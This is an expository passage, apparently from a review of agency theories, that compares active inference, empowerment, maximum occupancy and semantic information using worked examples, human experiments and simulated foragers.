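Observing more of the same behaviour does not remove the problem. Bowling and colleagues prove that, once the discount is fixed, the reward is unique apart from its scale, but only given the agent's preferences between *all* histories and gambles. Behaviour in a single environment reveals few of those preferences. An observer who watches the can-collecting robot recharge every evening cannot tell whether it values the charge, the warmth of the base or the route home. Moving the charger to a cold room would help to tell these apart.

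Active inference models are as flexible as reward models. The complete class theorem implies, roughly, that one can describe any behaviour as ideal Bayesian decision-making, given the right prior beliefs. So fitting a person's choices with an active inference model is no more informative than fitting them with a reward model. To compare the two usefully, researchers have to limit what each model may assume and test which does better.

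### A test with human participants

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) attempted such a comparison. They asked 25 people to collect apples in a simulated forest, paid them more for collecting more apples, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. On each of 120 trials, participants chose between a safe path that always gave 6 apples and a risky one that gave between 0 and 12. The risky path was randomly good or bad on each trial, and on some trials participants could first give a forest ranger one apple to find out which it was.

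The risky path gave 9.6 apples on average when it was good and 2.4 when it was bad. If the two are equally common, someone who never asks the ranger can expect 6 apples from either path. Someone who asks, then takes the risky path when it is good and the safe path when it is bad, can expect 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after giving one to the ranger. Participants nearly always asked when they could. A reward maximiser who knew the averages would have done the same, so the participants' choice to ask is not in itself evidence for active inference.

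The participants did not know the averages at first, however, and had to learn them by trying the risky path, so different models could predict different choices. Zhang and colleagues fitted three models to each person's choices. Their active inference model had five adjustable parameters, including separate weights for learning about the payoffs, for learning which kind of trial it was, and for apples. A simple reinforcement learning model had two parameters, and one that also learned a model of the task had three. The active inference model did best on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter.

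The fitted model also matched the course of learning quite well. When participants knew the risky path was bad, they sometimes took it early on and then mostly switched to the safe one, as if they were exploring. They still took the risky path occasionally in later trials, which the model did not predict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may have been forgetting the payoffs.

When participants did not know which kind of trial it was, they took the safe and risky paths about equally often. Zhang and colleagues say the participants showed no aversion to variability, although the paper's discussion describes them as leaning towards the safe path. If the equal split is right, it fits poorly with the T-maze account, in which active inference was supposed to capture a human aversion to gambles.

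The reviewers questioned what the comparison proved. The original version compared active inference only with the simpler reinforcement learning model, and one reviewer wrote that beating this model would not be strong evidence for active inference as such. Zhang and colleagues responded by adding the other reinforcement learning model. They also simulated choices from each of the three models and found that the model that generated the choices usually fitted them best, so the experiment could in principle distinguish between them.

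The journal *eLife* still judged the next version, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making* (2024), "useful but incomplete". The reviewer wanted to see the model's predictions beside people's choices, and objected that the analysis of brain activity made many comparisons without correcting for the false positives this produces. Zhang and colleagues added the predictions and the correction. Some of the brain regions then changed, and the one most strongly linked to the value of learning which kind of trial it was became the medial orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, instead of the middle temporal gyrus, at the side of the brain. They acknowledged to the reviewer that these results were "somewhat unstable". The journal rated the final version "valuable" and its evidence "solid".

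Another reviewer's comment prompted the change of title. Zhang and colleagues had mislabelled two kinds of information gain as "risk" and "ambiguity". A similar confusion, between ambiguity and information gain, had appeared in the explanation of the T-maze.

The main weakness of the comparison is still that neither reinforcement learning model had a bonus for exploring, whereas the active inference model had two, with adjustable weights. Its success may therefore show only that people explore more than a learner with no reason to explore. A fairer comparison would use a reward learner with a similar information bonus. That learner might fit the choices just as well, since the active inference model already represented what people wanted as the number of apples they received.

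## Agents that maximise control or variety of action

An active inference agent needs someone to supply a distribution of preferred outcomes. Two other proposals instead base an agent's behaviour on what it is able to do. In the first, agents seek states in which their actions can make the most difference; in the second, they seek a future in which they can do as many different things as possible. Neither proposal includes food or safety as a goal, yet simulated agents built on them find food and avoid predators.

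### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, objected to having to design and adjust a utility function for each new case. They proposed a single quantity for any agent that can sense and act. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and s is the present state. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do from s rather than what it does.

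In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its position and can stay still or move one square north, south, east or west. In the open it can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving three squares and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In two moves it can reach 13 squares from the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner.

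Noise reduces empowerment. A robot that can turn left or right has 1 bit of empowerment if its turns always work, but only 0.28 bits if one turn in five goes the wrong way. A robot with a flat battery has none, because nothing it tries will change what it senses. In an introduction also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive.

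Salge and colleagues explain why living things might care about empowerment. Most people would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick and free than imprisoned, even if they have no particular plans. Evolution could not have prepared animals for every situation, so it may have given them a general tendency to stay prepared. The hypothesis is that organisms with no specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, though Salge and colleagues do not regard the evidence as conclusive.

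The hypothesis would explain where a desire for control comes from, but it makes control a stand-in for reproductive success, and the two can conflict. For example, a Pacific salmon dies soon after it swims upriver to spawn, which leaves it with no empowerment.

Empowerment also depends on how finely the agent can sense. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) points out that if every action leads to a different state, as is usual in simulations of continuous, deterministic systems, empowerment is always at its maximum and every state scores the same. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a measure of empowerment per joule, notes that thermal and sensor noise limit what real bodies can distinguish. Real bodies therefore avoid the problem, but in a simulation the modeller has to choose the amount of noise.

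### Whether control prepares an agent for anything

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that researchers have often confused. Potential empowerment is the control an agent could exert from a state, and effective empowerment is the control it does exert with a particular set of skills. For example, a hiker on a mountain top has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down from it, so an agent that maximises potential empowerment will climb to the top and stay there. A hiker exercises effective empowerment by taking different trails on different days.

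They prove that potential empowerment is a kind of radius:

E(s) = min max D(p‖q)

Here p is any distribution of future states that the agent can bring about from s, and q is a central distribution, chosen to minimise its largest divergence from any p. For a single move in the open grid, each action leads to one square with certainty. The central distribution gives each of the five squares a probability of one fifth, and its divergence from each outcome is log₂ 5, as before.

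The most central state in this sense need not be in the middle of the map. In one simulation, an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top, and must carry the key to enter some parts of the grid. It fetches the key and then goes to the centre of the room. In a grid divided by a wall with a narrow opening, the opening has the highest empowerment if the agent looks far enough ahead.

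Salge and colleagues conjectured that empowerment is useful for a wide range of tasks, and a result from Ji and colleagues gives this some support. Ji and colleagues suppose that an agent first learns a set of skills, and that someone then assigns a random reward to each state without favouring any state. If there are finitely many states and the rewards are suitably scaled, the average return from the best skill is at least about half the information, in nats, that the choice of skill carries about the future state.

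But this is only a lower bound, so the state with more empowerment can still be the worse place to wait for a task. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with an example that is easy to quantify. From one state, an agent can reach either of two places without fail. From another, it can aim for any of three places, but it reaches its target only 80% of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other two. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. If each place's reward is drawn from a standard normal distribution, aiming for the best place earns 0.56 on average from the first state and 0.59 from the second.

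In continuous worlds the bound can fail altogether. An agent might have a huge number of skills with distinguishable results that all leave it in nearly the same place, and so earn nearly the same reward. Empowerment can also be useless if the rewards depend mainly on things the agent cannot control. This matters for animals because they need to control a few particular things, such as their temperature and water supply. To make empowerment a good guide for an animal, we would have to give more weight to control over those things, which would bring back the goals that empowerment was supposed to replace.

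### Whether people seek control

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults for a preference for control in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. Participants watched three machines, each with three slots, turn one star into another. The first machine always produced the same size of star. The second produced a big, medium or small star, depending on the size of the slot. The third produced the three sizes at random. The second machine offers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. The other two offer none, because the choice of slot does not affect the size of the star.

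Yiu and colleagues then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. The new slot on the second machine was correct, and 46% of children and 81% of adults chose it, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Participants also did better than chance when making hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness.

These tasks show that people recognise control and can use it, but not that they want it for its own sake, since anyone asked to make a small hat has a reason to prefer the machine that can reliably make one. A better test came at the end, when participants chose a machine to keep. For work that involved making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine. For play, 59% of adults but only 31% of children chose it, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups were more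 likely to choose the random machine for play than for work. Empowerment is supposed to guide behaviour when there is no particular task, but the children showed no preference for it when choosing a machine for play.

Studies of infants, which Yiu and colleagues review, provide better evidence. In the 1970s, experimenters tied a ribbon from a mobile to babies' feet so that kicking moved the mobile, and babies as young as three months learned to move it. In a 2023 study, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which gave them less movement to watch but let them compare the two. In other experiments, babies smiled when their actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. A reward for seeing the mobile move would not explain either result. Curiosity about what makes the mobile move might explain the alternation, but the smiling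 suggests that babies enjoy being in control. If so, they find control rewarding, which is evidence for empowerment but not against reward.

### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent's goal is to go through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. Under this maximum occupancy principle, an agent eats so that it can keep moving about, whereas most theories treat movement as a way to get rewards such as food.

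They model the agent as an MDP and give each path a return:

R = −Σ γᵗ ln[ π(aₜ | sₜ)^α × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)^β ]

Here π is the agent's policy, p gives the probability of the next state, γ is the discount rate, and α and β are weights. An unlikely action adds more to the return than a likely one, and so does an unlikely change of state if β is above zero. The average return is

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [ αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

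This is path occupancy, the discounted entropy of the agent's future actions and states.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets their requirements. Let C(p) be the occupancy gained from a step with probability p. They require C to be smooth and to fall as p rises, and the occupancy of a two-step path to be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. Two successive steps with probabilities p and q have joint probability pq, so in effect C(pq) must equal C(p) + C(q). Only a logarithm satisfies this, which gives C(p) = −k ln p for a positive constant k, and the average of −ln p is entropy.

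The proof shows how to measure occupancy, but not that agents try to maximise it. It also implies that α and β are equal, because the probability of a step is the probability of the action times that of the resulting state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues nevertheless allow any mixture of the two, and set β to 0 in many of their simulations. The value of β matters only when the world is random, because in a deterministic world the next state has no entropy once the action is known. In a random world, the modeller has to decide how much the agent values randomness it did not produce.

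The best policy follows from the value of each state:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{ [ βH(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V*(s′) ] / α }

π*(a | s) = exp{ [ βH(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V*(s′) ] / α } / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent is more likely to take actions that lead to states with a varied future, but it gives every available action some probability.

When β = 0, this makes an agent value actions that have no effect. If a state has n actions that all lead straight back to it, its value is α ln n / (1 − γ). With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, a cell with nine buttons that do nothing has a value of 22.0, while an endless open grid with five moves has a value of 16.1, so the agent prefers the cell. An empowerment maximiser would prefer the grid, because the buttons change nothing it senses. An occupancy agent's variety therefore depends on how the modeller lists its actions.

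### A safe action and a fatal one

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Once an agent is dead, it has only one available action forever, so the entropy and value of being dead are both zero.

Suppose an agent has two actions. One is safe and leaves it where it is, and the other kills it. With α = 1 and β = 0, the value of being alive satisfies

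V = ln( e^(γV) + 1 )

where the 1 comes from the fatal action, since e⁰ = 1. The probability of choosing that action is 1/(e^(γV) + 1). If γ is 0.9, V is 1.80 and the agent chooses death 16.5% of the time. It lives for about six steps on average. If γ is 0.99, V is 3.41, the probability falls to 3.3%, and the agent lives for about 30 steps. An agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it was alive would never choose the fatal action at either discount rate.

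The agent takes these risks because it has no other way to vary its actions. If it always chose the safe action, its behaviour would have no entropy and its life would be worth no more to it than death. Giving it a second safe action lowers the probability of choosing death at γ = 0.9 from 16.5% to 0.1%. So an occupancy agent values life only for the choices life offers, and takes more risks when it has fewer safe choices.

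### Occupancy agents in simulations

In the main experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in an arena of four rooms with a food source in a corner of each. The agent could move in eight directions or stay still. Each step used one unit of energy, a visit to a food source restored a fixed amount, and an agent with no energy died. They compared the occupancy agent with one rewarded for food and one that moved at random. To make the comparison fairer, they had the reward seeker take enough random actions to survive about as long as the occupancy agent.

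With a food gain of 10 units and a maximum of 100, the occupancy agent visited all four rooms over 50,000 steps. It wandered when it had plenty of energy and went almost straight to food when it was running low. The reward seeker spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker starved before exploring much of the arena.

The comparison with the random walker is more informative than the one with the reward seeker, because it shows that an agent must sometimes behave predictably, for example by eating, to maximise variety over its lifetime. The reward seeker stayed near food because food was its only source of reward, and a designer who wanted it to explore would have given it a different reward.

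In a variation, actions in one room had random results. When β is above zero, the constantly unpredictable states make such a room attractive, and agents with a higher β spent more time there. Agents with a higher discount rate spent less time there, because they could not reliably get food from inside it.

In another simulation, the agent was a mouse chased by a cat in a space that contained the mouse's home, a food source and an obstacle. The mouse would tease the cat and lead it round the obstacle, which left the way to the food clear. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded with 1 for each step it stayed alive found the same trick, but went clockwise up to 90% of the time. The two mice lived about equally long, so the trick can be attributed to the need to survive, and its use in both directions to maximising variety.

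The cartpole, a standard test in control engineering, consists of a cart with a hinged pole on top. The trial ends if the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge. Over 200,000 steps, an agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, where it was safest. The occupancy agent constantly swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. When they made the cart's movements unreliable in the right half of the arena, agents with a higher β spent more time there, which sometimes made their lives much shorter.

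Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, ending each trial if its body touched the ground or rose too high. Without a reward signal from the environment, it learned to stand, walk, jump and spin. A robot that received a reward of 1 for each time step it stayed up survived about as long, but spent long periods without going anywhere. When the trial included hunger and a food source, the occupancy robot went directly to the food and then began to roam. This is good evidence that the method works for complicated bodies.

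A simulation described as a basic form of altruism is less convincing. The agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random, and can open or close a fence that confines the pet. With α and β both at 1, the agent leaves the fence open nearly all the time. With β at 0, it leaves it open about half the time. But the pet's position is part of the state, so a free pet simply makes the agent's world less predictable, as a randomly bouncing ball would.

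### Two uncertain food sources

In these simulations the agent knew the state of its world. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to POMDPs, where the agent can observe the state only partially, and compared it with active inference and empowerment. Their simulated world is a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only when standing on it. It can store up to 30 units of energy, uses one per step and gains 15 from a meal.

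The occupancy agent kept moving between the two sources. The active inference agent settled at one source when it always chose the action with the lowest expected free energy. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source.

The empowerment result was more or less inevitable because the agent looked five moves ahead and the sources were eight moves apart. At one source, it could not take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that looking ten moves ahead would have taken too much computation. The number of action sequences to consider would have risen from 3,125 to nearly 10 million. We don't know what an empowerment agent that looked further ahead would have done.

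The active inference result depends heavily on a parameter called the inverse temperature, which sets how strictly the agent follows its scores. At 0.5, the agent wandered over most of the grid, visited both sources in at least 80% of its lives, and survived for an average of 539 steps. At 10, it spent 99.8% of its time at a single source and survived for 4,883 steps. For the closest comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a value of 0.8, which made the agent's choices about as random as the occupancy agent's and its life about as long:

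| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

No value of the parameter made the active inference agent switch as often as the occupancy agent, so randomness alone does not explain the difference between the two agents as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote built them.

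The difference between the agents may come from how the active inference agent was set up rather than from the two theories. The agent equally preferred every position and energy level except zero energy, which had a preference probability of one in a million. Preferences over whole paths could instead have favoured moving between the food sources. The agent also avoided ambiguity, and because it could see food only while standing on it, this drew it to the sources even when it was not hungry.

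Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also had to choose the active inference agent's penalty for dying. A preference for death of one in a million implies a penalty of about 1,382, because a dead agent stays in the worst state for ever. With that penalty, the agent lived far longer but became cautious and almost entirely predictable whenever its energy was low. With no penalty and a fairly random policy, it rated near-starvation above a full store of energy. They used a penalty of 100, which implies a preference for death of 0.37, because the agent then both survived and explored. They acknowledge that this makes the agent in the comparison inconsistent, since the value placed on death differs between its preferences and its final score.

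They say that the occupancy agent, by contrast, "has no parameter to tune". This is nearly right, because the weight α does not affect the agent's behaviour when β is 0, but someone still has to choose the discount rate, which they set to 0.99 for both agents. The example of the safe and fatal actions shows how much the choice of discount rate can matter.

### Constrained entropy

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that all three theories describe agents that maximise entropy within limits. Empowerment can be written as

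I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

so an empowered agent has a wide variety of outcomes available and can predict which action leads to which. Active inference also favours variety, subject to the agent's preferences. Maximum occupancy appears to have no constraint, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a negative β would make it similar to empowerment, because the agent would then avoid unpredictable results.

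This helps to explain the difference in the food experiment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had argued that active inference leads to fixed, predictable behaviour. Kiefer replies that this is true only of some versions, and that a full treatment of planning as inference also maximises the entropy of the agent's choices. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active inference agent could choose at random, but only the occupancy agent's score for a state gave credit for being able to choose at random later. The experiment did not test an active inference agent whose score included this credit at every step, which might well have moved between the sources more often.

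Kiefer's account is useful for comparing the theories, but it doesn't explain where goals come from. All three agents pursue variety, and their constraints largely determine why one eats and another stays at home. In active inference the constraint is the preference distribution. Maximum occupancy would have an advantage if its agents could really work without someone supplying a constraint.

### Whether an occupancy agent has a reward

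Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that they "abandon the idea of reward maximization", but their agent maximises a discounted sum of numbers, just as a reward maximiser does. They reply that these numbers are a different kind of reward, which they call intrinsic because it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities of moving between states. By their definition, an extrinsic reward depends only on the state and action, so it stays the same whatever the agent learns and however its policy changes. The can-collecting robot's reward is extrinsic because a can is worth 1 however often the robot finds one. An occupancy agent values an action less as it becomes more habitual, so its reward is intrinsic.

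This distinction matters because an occupancy agent has to vary its behaviour, which no Markov reward can require. However, the distinction does not separate the agent's own goals from goals that a designer gave it. By this definition, a fixed reward for staying alive is extrinsic and a reward for moving unpredictably is intrinsic, even if the same engineer programmed both.

Maximum occupancy and empowerment both dispense with extrinsic rewards but keep an objective. Salge and colleagues call empowerment a "pseudo-utility" because it gives every state a value and the agent prefers states with higher values. Neither theory is an improvement on reward maximisation for someone who thinks agents should not have to maximise anything.

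Maximum occupancy explains goals better. Its objective doesn't include food or cats, yet the agents eat when they are hungry and run away when the cat is close, and we can derive both behaviours from the objective and the rules of the simulated world. But many other objectives would have led to the same behaviour. An agent that collects pebbles also has to eat if it can starve, and the mouse with a reward for survival also escaped from the cat. Only the variety of the agents' behaviour specifically supports maximum occupancy, and they were designed to maximise that variety.

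The derivation also relies on the rules about energy and death, which the modeller wrote, and changing these rules can change the agent's behaviour. In the example with one safe and one fatal action, suppose a dead agent has two actions available instead of one, although neither does anything. The agent then chooses death half the time, whatever the discount rate. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report a similar result when they change the objective to measure the entropy of the agent's actions relative to choosing uniformly among those available. A state with many actions is then no better than a state with one, so the agent behaves as a random walker and makes no effort to avoid death.

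Kiefer objects that the usual rule is physically backwards. When an animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter can take on far more arrangements. Death therefore increases entropy, so an agent that only maximised entropy should seek it. Simulated agents avoid death only because the model assumes from the start that there is an agent with a set of actions, which it loses when it dies.

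A defender could reply that the principle, at least with β at 0, is about the variety of an agent's actions and not the disorder of its molecules. A dead mouse does nothing, so it is reasonable to give it no choices. This seems right, and it makes the rule about death less arbitrary than a reward that a designer picks for a task. But the modeller still has to specify which physical changes count as the mouse's actions and when there is no longer a mouse to perform them. Given those facts, maximum occupancy can explain why the mouse looks for food, but not what makes it an agent or why all its actions depend on its being alive.

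## Information a system needs in order to go on existing

The maximum occupancy principle assumes that an animal's choices end when it dies. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) start from survival and ask which part of a system's information about its environment helps it go on existing. They call that part semantic information. They call the rest, which is only correlation, syntactic information.

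Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition of meaningful information that depends only on how a system and its environment behave from now on, so they rejected two other definitions. An economist would say that tomorrow's share prices are meaningful to a trader because they help the trader make money, but then the goal comes from whoever chose the trader's utility function. A biologist might say that a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at black spots fed the frog's ancestors. That explanation depends on evolutionary history, so it can't apply to a newly made synthetic cell.

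### Scrambling what a system knows

The researcher first divides the world into a system and an environment, then chooses a period of time and a probability distribution over the states in which the two begin. They interact until the period ends, and the researcher measures the system's viability, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert define as negative entropy:

V = −H(final state of the system)

This entropy describes a population, not an individual. If many birds each lived in their own forest, it would measure how varied their physical states were a year later. Death increases entropy, as Kiefer pointed out, so a population with very high entropy must be mostly dead.

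Kolchinsky and Wolpert make this precise with a bound. If a system has N possible states and can sustain itself in only n of them, then approximately

P(viable) ≤ (log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ n)

For the bacterium *E. coli*, the paper cites an estimate that puts the denominator at about 46 million bits. If the entropy of an *E. coli* population is only 4.6 million bits below its maximum, at most a tenth of the bacteria can be alive.

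To find out whether information matters, the researcher repeats the process after scrambling the correlations between system and environment, and compares the final viabilities. The difference is the value of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples:

- *Rocks in fields, over a year.* If we swap the rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble to dust, so their information has almost no value.
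- *Hurricanes over the summer Caribbean, over an hour.* A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm water to cold air, but it does just as well over another patch of warm water. Its information has little value either.
- *Birds that have hidden food in a forest, over a year.* If we move each bird to a random forest, it can't find its food and is more likely to die. Its information has a high value.

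A thermostat, like a rock, doesn't need information about its surroundings to go on existing. Swapping thermostats' temperature readings would leave some rooms too cold, but it wouldn't damage the thermostats.

The information a system needs in order to go on existing depends on the period considered as well as on the system. A bird's memory of where to find food doesn't affect whether it survives the next minute, or whether it survives the next two centuries, since it will die within that time with or without the memory.

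### A bird with two food sites

The value of information can be calculated in a small example. Food is equally likely to be at either of two sites, and a bird remembers which site has it. The bird flies there, eats and forgets the site, so every surviving bird ends in the same state. A bird that goes to the wrong site starves, and its remains are equally likely to be in any of eight states.

If the birds' memories are intact, they all survive and the final entropy is 0. If we shuffle the memories among the birds, half of them go to the wrong site. A bird then has a probability of 1/2 of ending in the living state and 1/16 of ending in each of the dead ones, so the entropy is

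½ × log₂ 2 + 8 × (1/16) × log₂ 16 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 bits

Scrambling 1 bit of memory costs 2.5 bits of viability, which is the value of the information.

Suppose the bird also remembers which of eight trees it slept in last spring, and that this memory never affects what it does. It now has 4 bits of information about the forest, 3 of them useless. Scrambling all 4 bits still lowers viability by 2.5 bits, so we can't use this comparison to identify which bits matter.

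Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore consider partial interventions. Each one merges some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer distinguish them, and leaves other distinctions intact. For each amount of information preserved, they record the highest viability the system can still achieve. In the example, this information/viability curve rises from −2.5 with no information to 0 with 1 bit, then stays flat up to 4 bits.

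The optimal intervention preserves as little information as possible without reducing viability. Here it keeps the bird's information about the food site and scrambles its information about the tree. The information that remains is semantic, so the bird has 1 bit of semantic information out of 4, a "semantic efficiency" of 25%.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that lives in a row of five places, with food in one of them. The agent starts in the middle, its memory records exactly where the food is, and it eats if it comes within one place of the food. It has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food's location, but only 1.37 bits are semantic, because food in any of the three middle places is already within reach and distinguishing between them doesn't help the agent. Under their method, the semantic content of a memory of food in the second place is that the food is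 equally likely to be in the second, third or fourth.

The value of this agent's information was 22.1 bits, but that figure depends heavily on the modellers' choice to give the dead state an entropy of 100 bits. With its memory scrambled, the agent starves about a quarter of the time. Raising the dead state's entropy to 200 bits would roughly double the value but leave the 1.37 bits of semantic information unchanged.

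These examples concern *stored* semantic information, which the system has at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *observed* semantic information for what it picks up along the way, as a bacterium does when it senses food and swims towards it. They replace mutual information with transfer entropy,

I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ)

which measures how much the environment's present state Y reveals about the system's next state X, beyond what the system's own present state reveals. The intervention leaves the starting states alone and scrambles the environment's influence on the system at every step.

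### Finding agents automatically

So far the researcher has chosen the system, the period and the initial distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching instead for the combination that maximises semantic information. They propose that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent, so the search would identify agents from a physical description of the world. We would not need to know beforehand where an organism ends, which the Markov blanket did not determine.

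They leave open which measure the search should maximise, but the choice affects how it rates agents. In their simulations, an agent that moves away from where it believes the food is has 1.37 bits of semantic information, exactly as much as the agent that finds its food, because semantic information includes any information that affects viability, for better or worse. A search that maximised the amount of semantic information would therefore rate the two equally, even though the value of the first agent's information is −13.7 bits.

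Searching for the highest *value* of stored information has a different problem, because luck can be counted as knowledge. Suppose an avalanche will sweep down one side of a valley or the other, and the initial distribution places every rock on the side that will be safe. Scrambling this correlation crushes half the rocks. If, apart from position, a crushed rock can end up in eight states and an intact one in only one, the value of the rock's information is 2.5 bits, the same as the bird's. Observed semantic information avoids this result because the rock doesn't respond to any sign of the avalanche. This measure therefore seems the better basis for a test of agency.

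The search would also be enormous. A model with n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is over a billion for 30 variables, and each division has its own periods, distributions and interventions to try. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) modelled a planet on which black daisies absorb sunlight and white daisies reflect it, together keeping the temperature fit for daisies. The model has four variables and so 14 possible divisions. They chose the one they found most natural, with the two daisy populations as the agent and the temperature and starlight as its environment. They left out the interventions because trying all of them was computationally infeasible, so they could measure how strongly the daisies and the planet were correlated, but not which correlations the daisies needed.

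### How much a forager needs to know

The theory's first application to a fairly realistic organism was a simulation of foraging. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) puts an agent in a large square where food appears at random and decays. The agent moves in a straight line until it detects food within a radius R, then heads for the food and eats it once the distance is less than a smaller radius r. The agent burns energy at a constant rate and dies when it has none left. The paper defines viability as the agent's expected lifetime.

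Adding noise to the agent's sensor scrambled its information about the direction of the food. A noise level η of 0 gives the exact direction, and a level of 1 gives a random one. At levels in between, the error is equally likely to be anything up to 180η degrees in either direction, so each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. The simulation covered 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

Noise made almost no difference to the agent's lifetime until it reached a critical level, and then lifetimes fell sharply. The reason is geometrical. An agent that sets off at a slight angle still passes close enough to eat, but one that sets off at a larger angle can miss. The critical noise level is

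η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

If the agent can detect food from twice as far away as it can eat it, it can tolerate errors of up to 30 degrees. That corresponds to η = 1/6, or 2.6 bits per detection, which Sowinski and colleagues call the semantic threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on the agent's speed or metabolism, and it was the same whether agents searched by random walks or by a mixture of short and long trips. Each extra bit increased lifetime most close to the threshold.

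Above the threshold, more information increases viability very slightly, because a more accurate heading shortens the forager's path a little. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so applied strictly it would count every extra bit as semantic. Since an exact direction takes infinitely many bits to specify, the forager would then have infinite semantic information. Researchers therefore have to decide how much loss of viability to ignore.

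*Semantic Information in MC* (2024), where MC stands for molecular communication, defines semantic information as the least information with which a simulated bacterium achieves a chosen percentage of its maximum viability. The bacterium needed only three of its nine receptors to reach that level when nutrients were scarce, and four at two higher rates of nutrient supply.

The foraging model also exposes an awkward consequence of defining agency by semantic information. An agent with a completely random sensor still bumps into food, and has an expected lifetime of

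(initial energy / metabolic rate) / (1 − v/v*)

where v is its speed and v* is a critical speed that falls as food becomes more plentiful. At half the critical speed, it lives twice as long as its initial energy would allow. Above the critical speed, it is effectively immortal, however bad its sensor. Information then makes no difference to its survival, so it has no semantic information. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's proposal, the forager would stop being an agent if someone scattered enough food around it, even though it would still detect food, turn towards it and eat it.

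### What energy does and does not determine

The laws of thermodynamics require at least k_BT ln 2 of energy to acquire one bit of information, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. That is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with the benefit of knowing which of two places contains a hamburger with a million joules of energy. An agent that guesses misses half a million joules on average, so the bit provides about 10²⁶ times the minimum energy needed to acquire it. They define the thermodynamic multiplier as the value of a system's information divided by the amount of it. The multiplier is 2.5 for the bird that remembers only its food site, but 0.6 if the bird also remembers the tree, so by this measure the second bird would do better not to have the information at all.

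Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, derive a limit on the work an agent can extract when its actions affect what it observes next. In each round, the agent receives an observation in the form of a physical state and replaces it with an action. In units of k_BT ln 2, the average work per round is at most the average of

H(A | M) − H(O | M)

where A is the action, O is the observation that follows, and M is the agent's memory just before the observation arrives. A predictable observation is an ordered state, and letting an ordered state become disordered can do work, as letting compressed gas expand can. The agent therefore gains from being able to predict its observations, and from acting in ways that its own memory can't predict.

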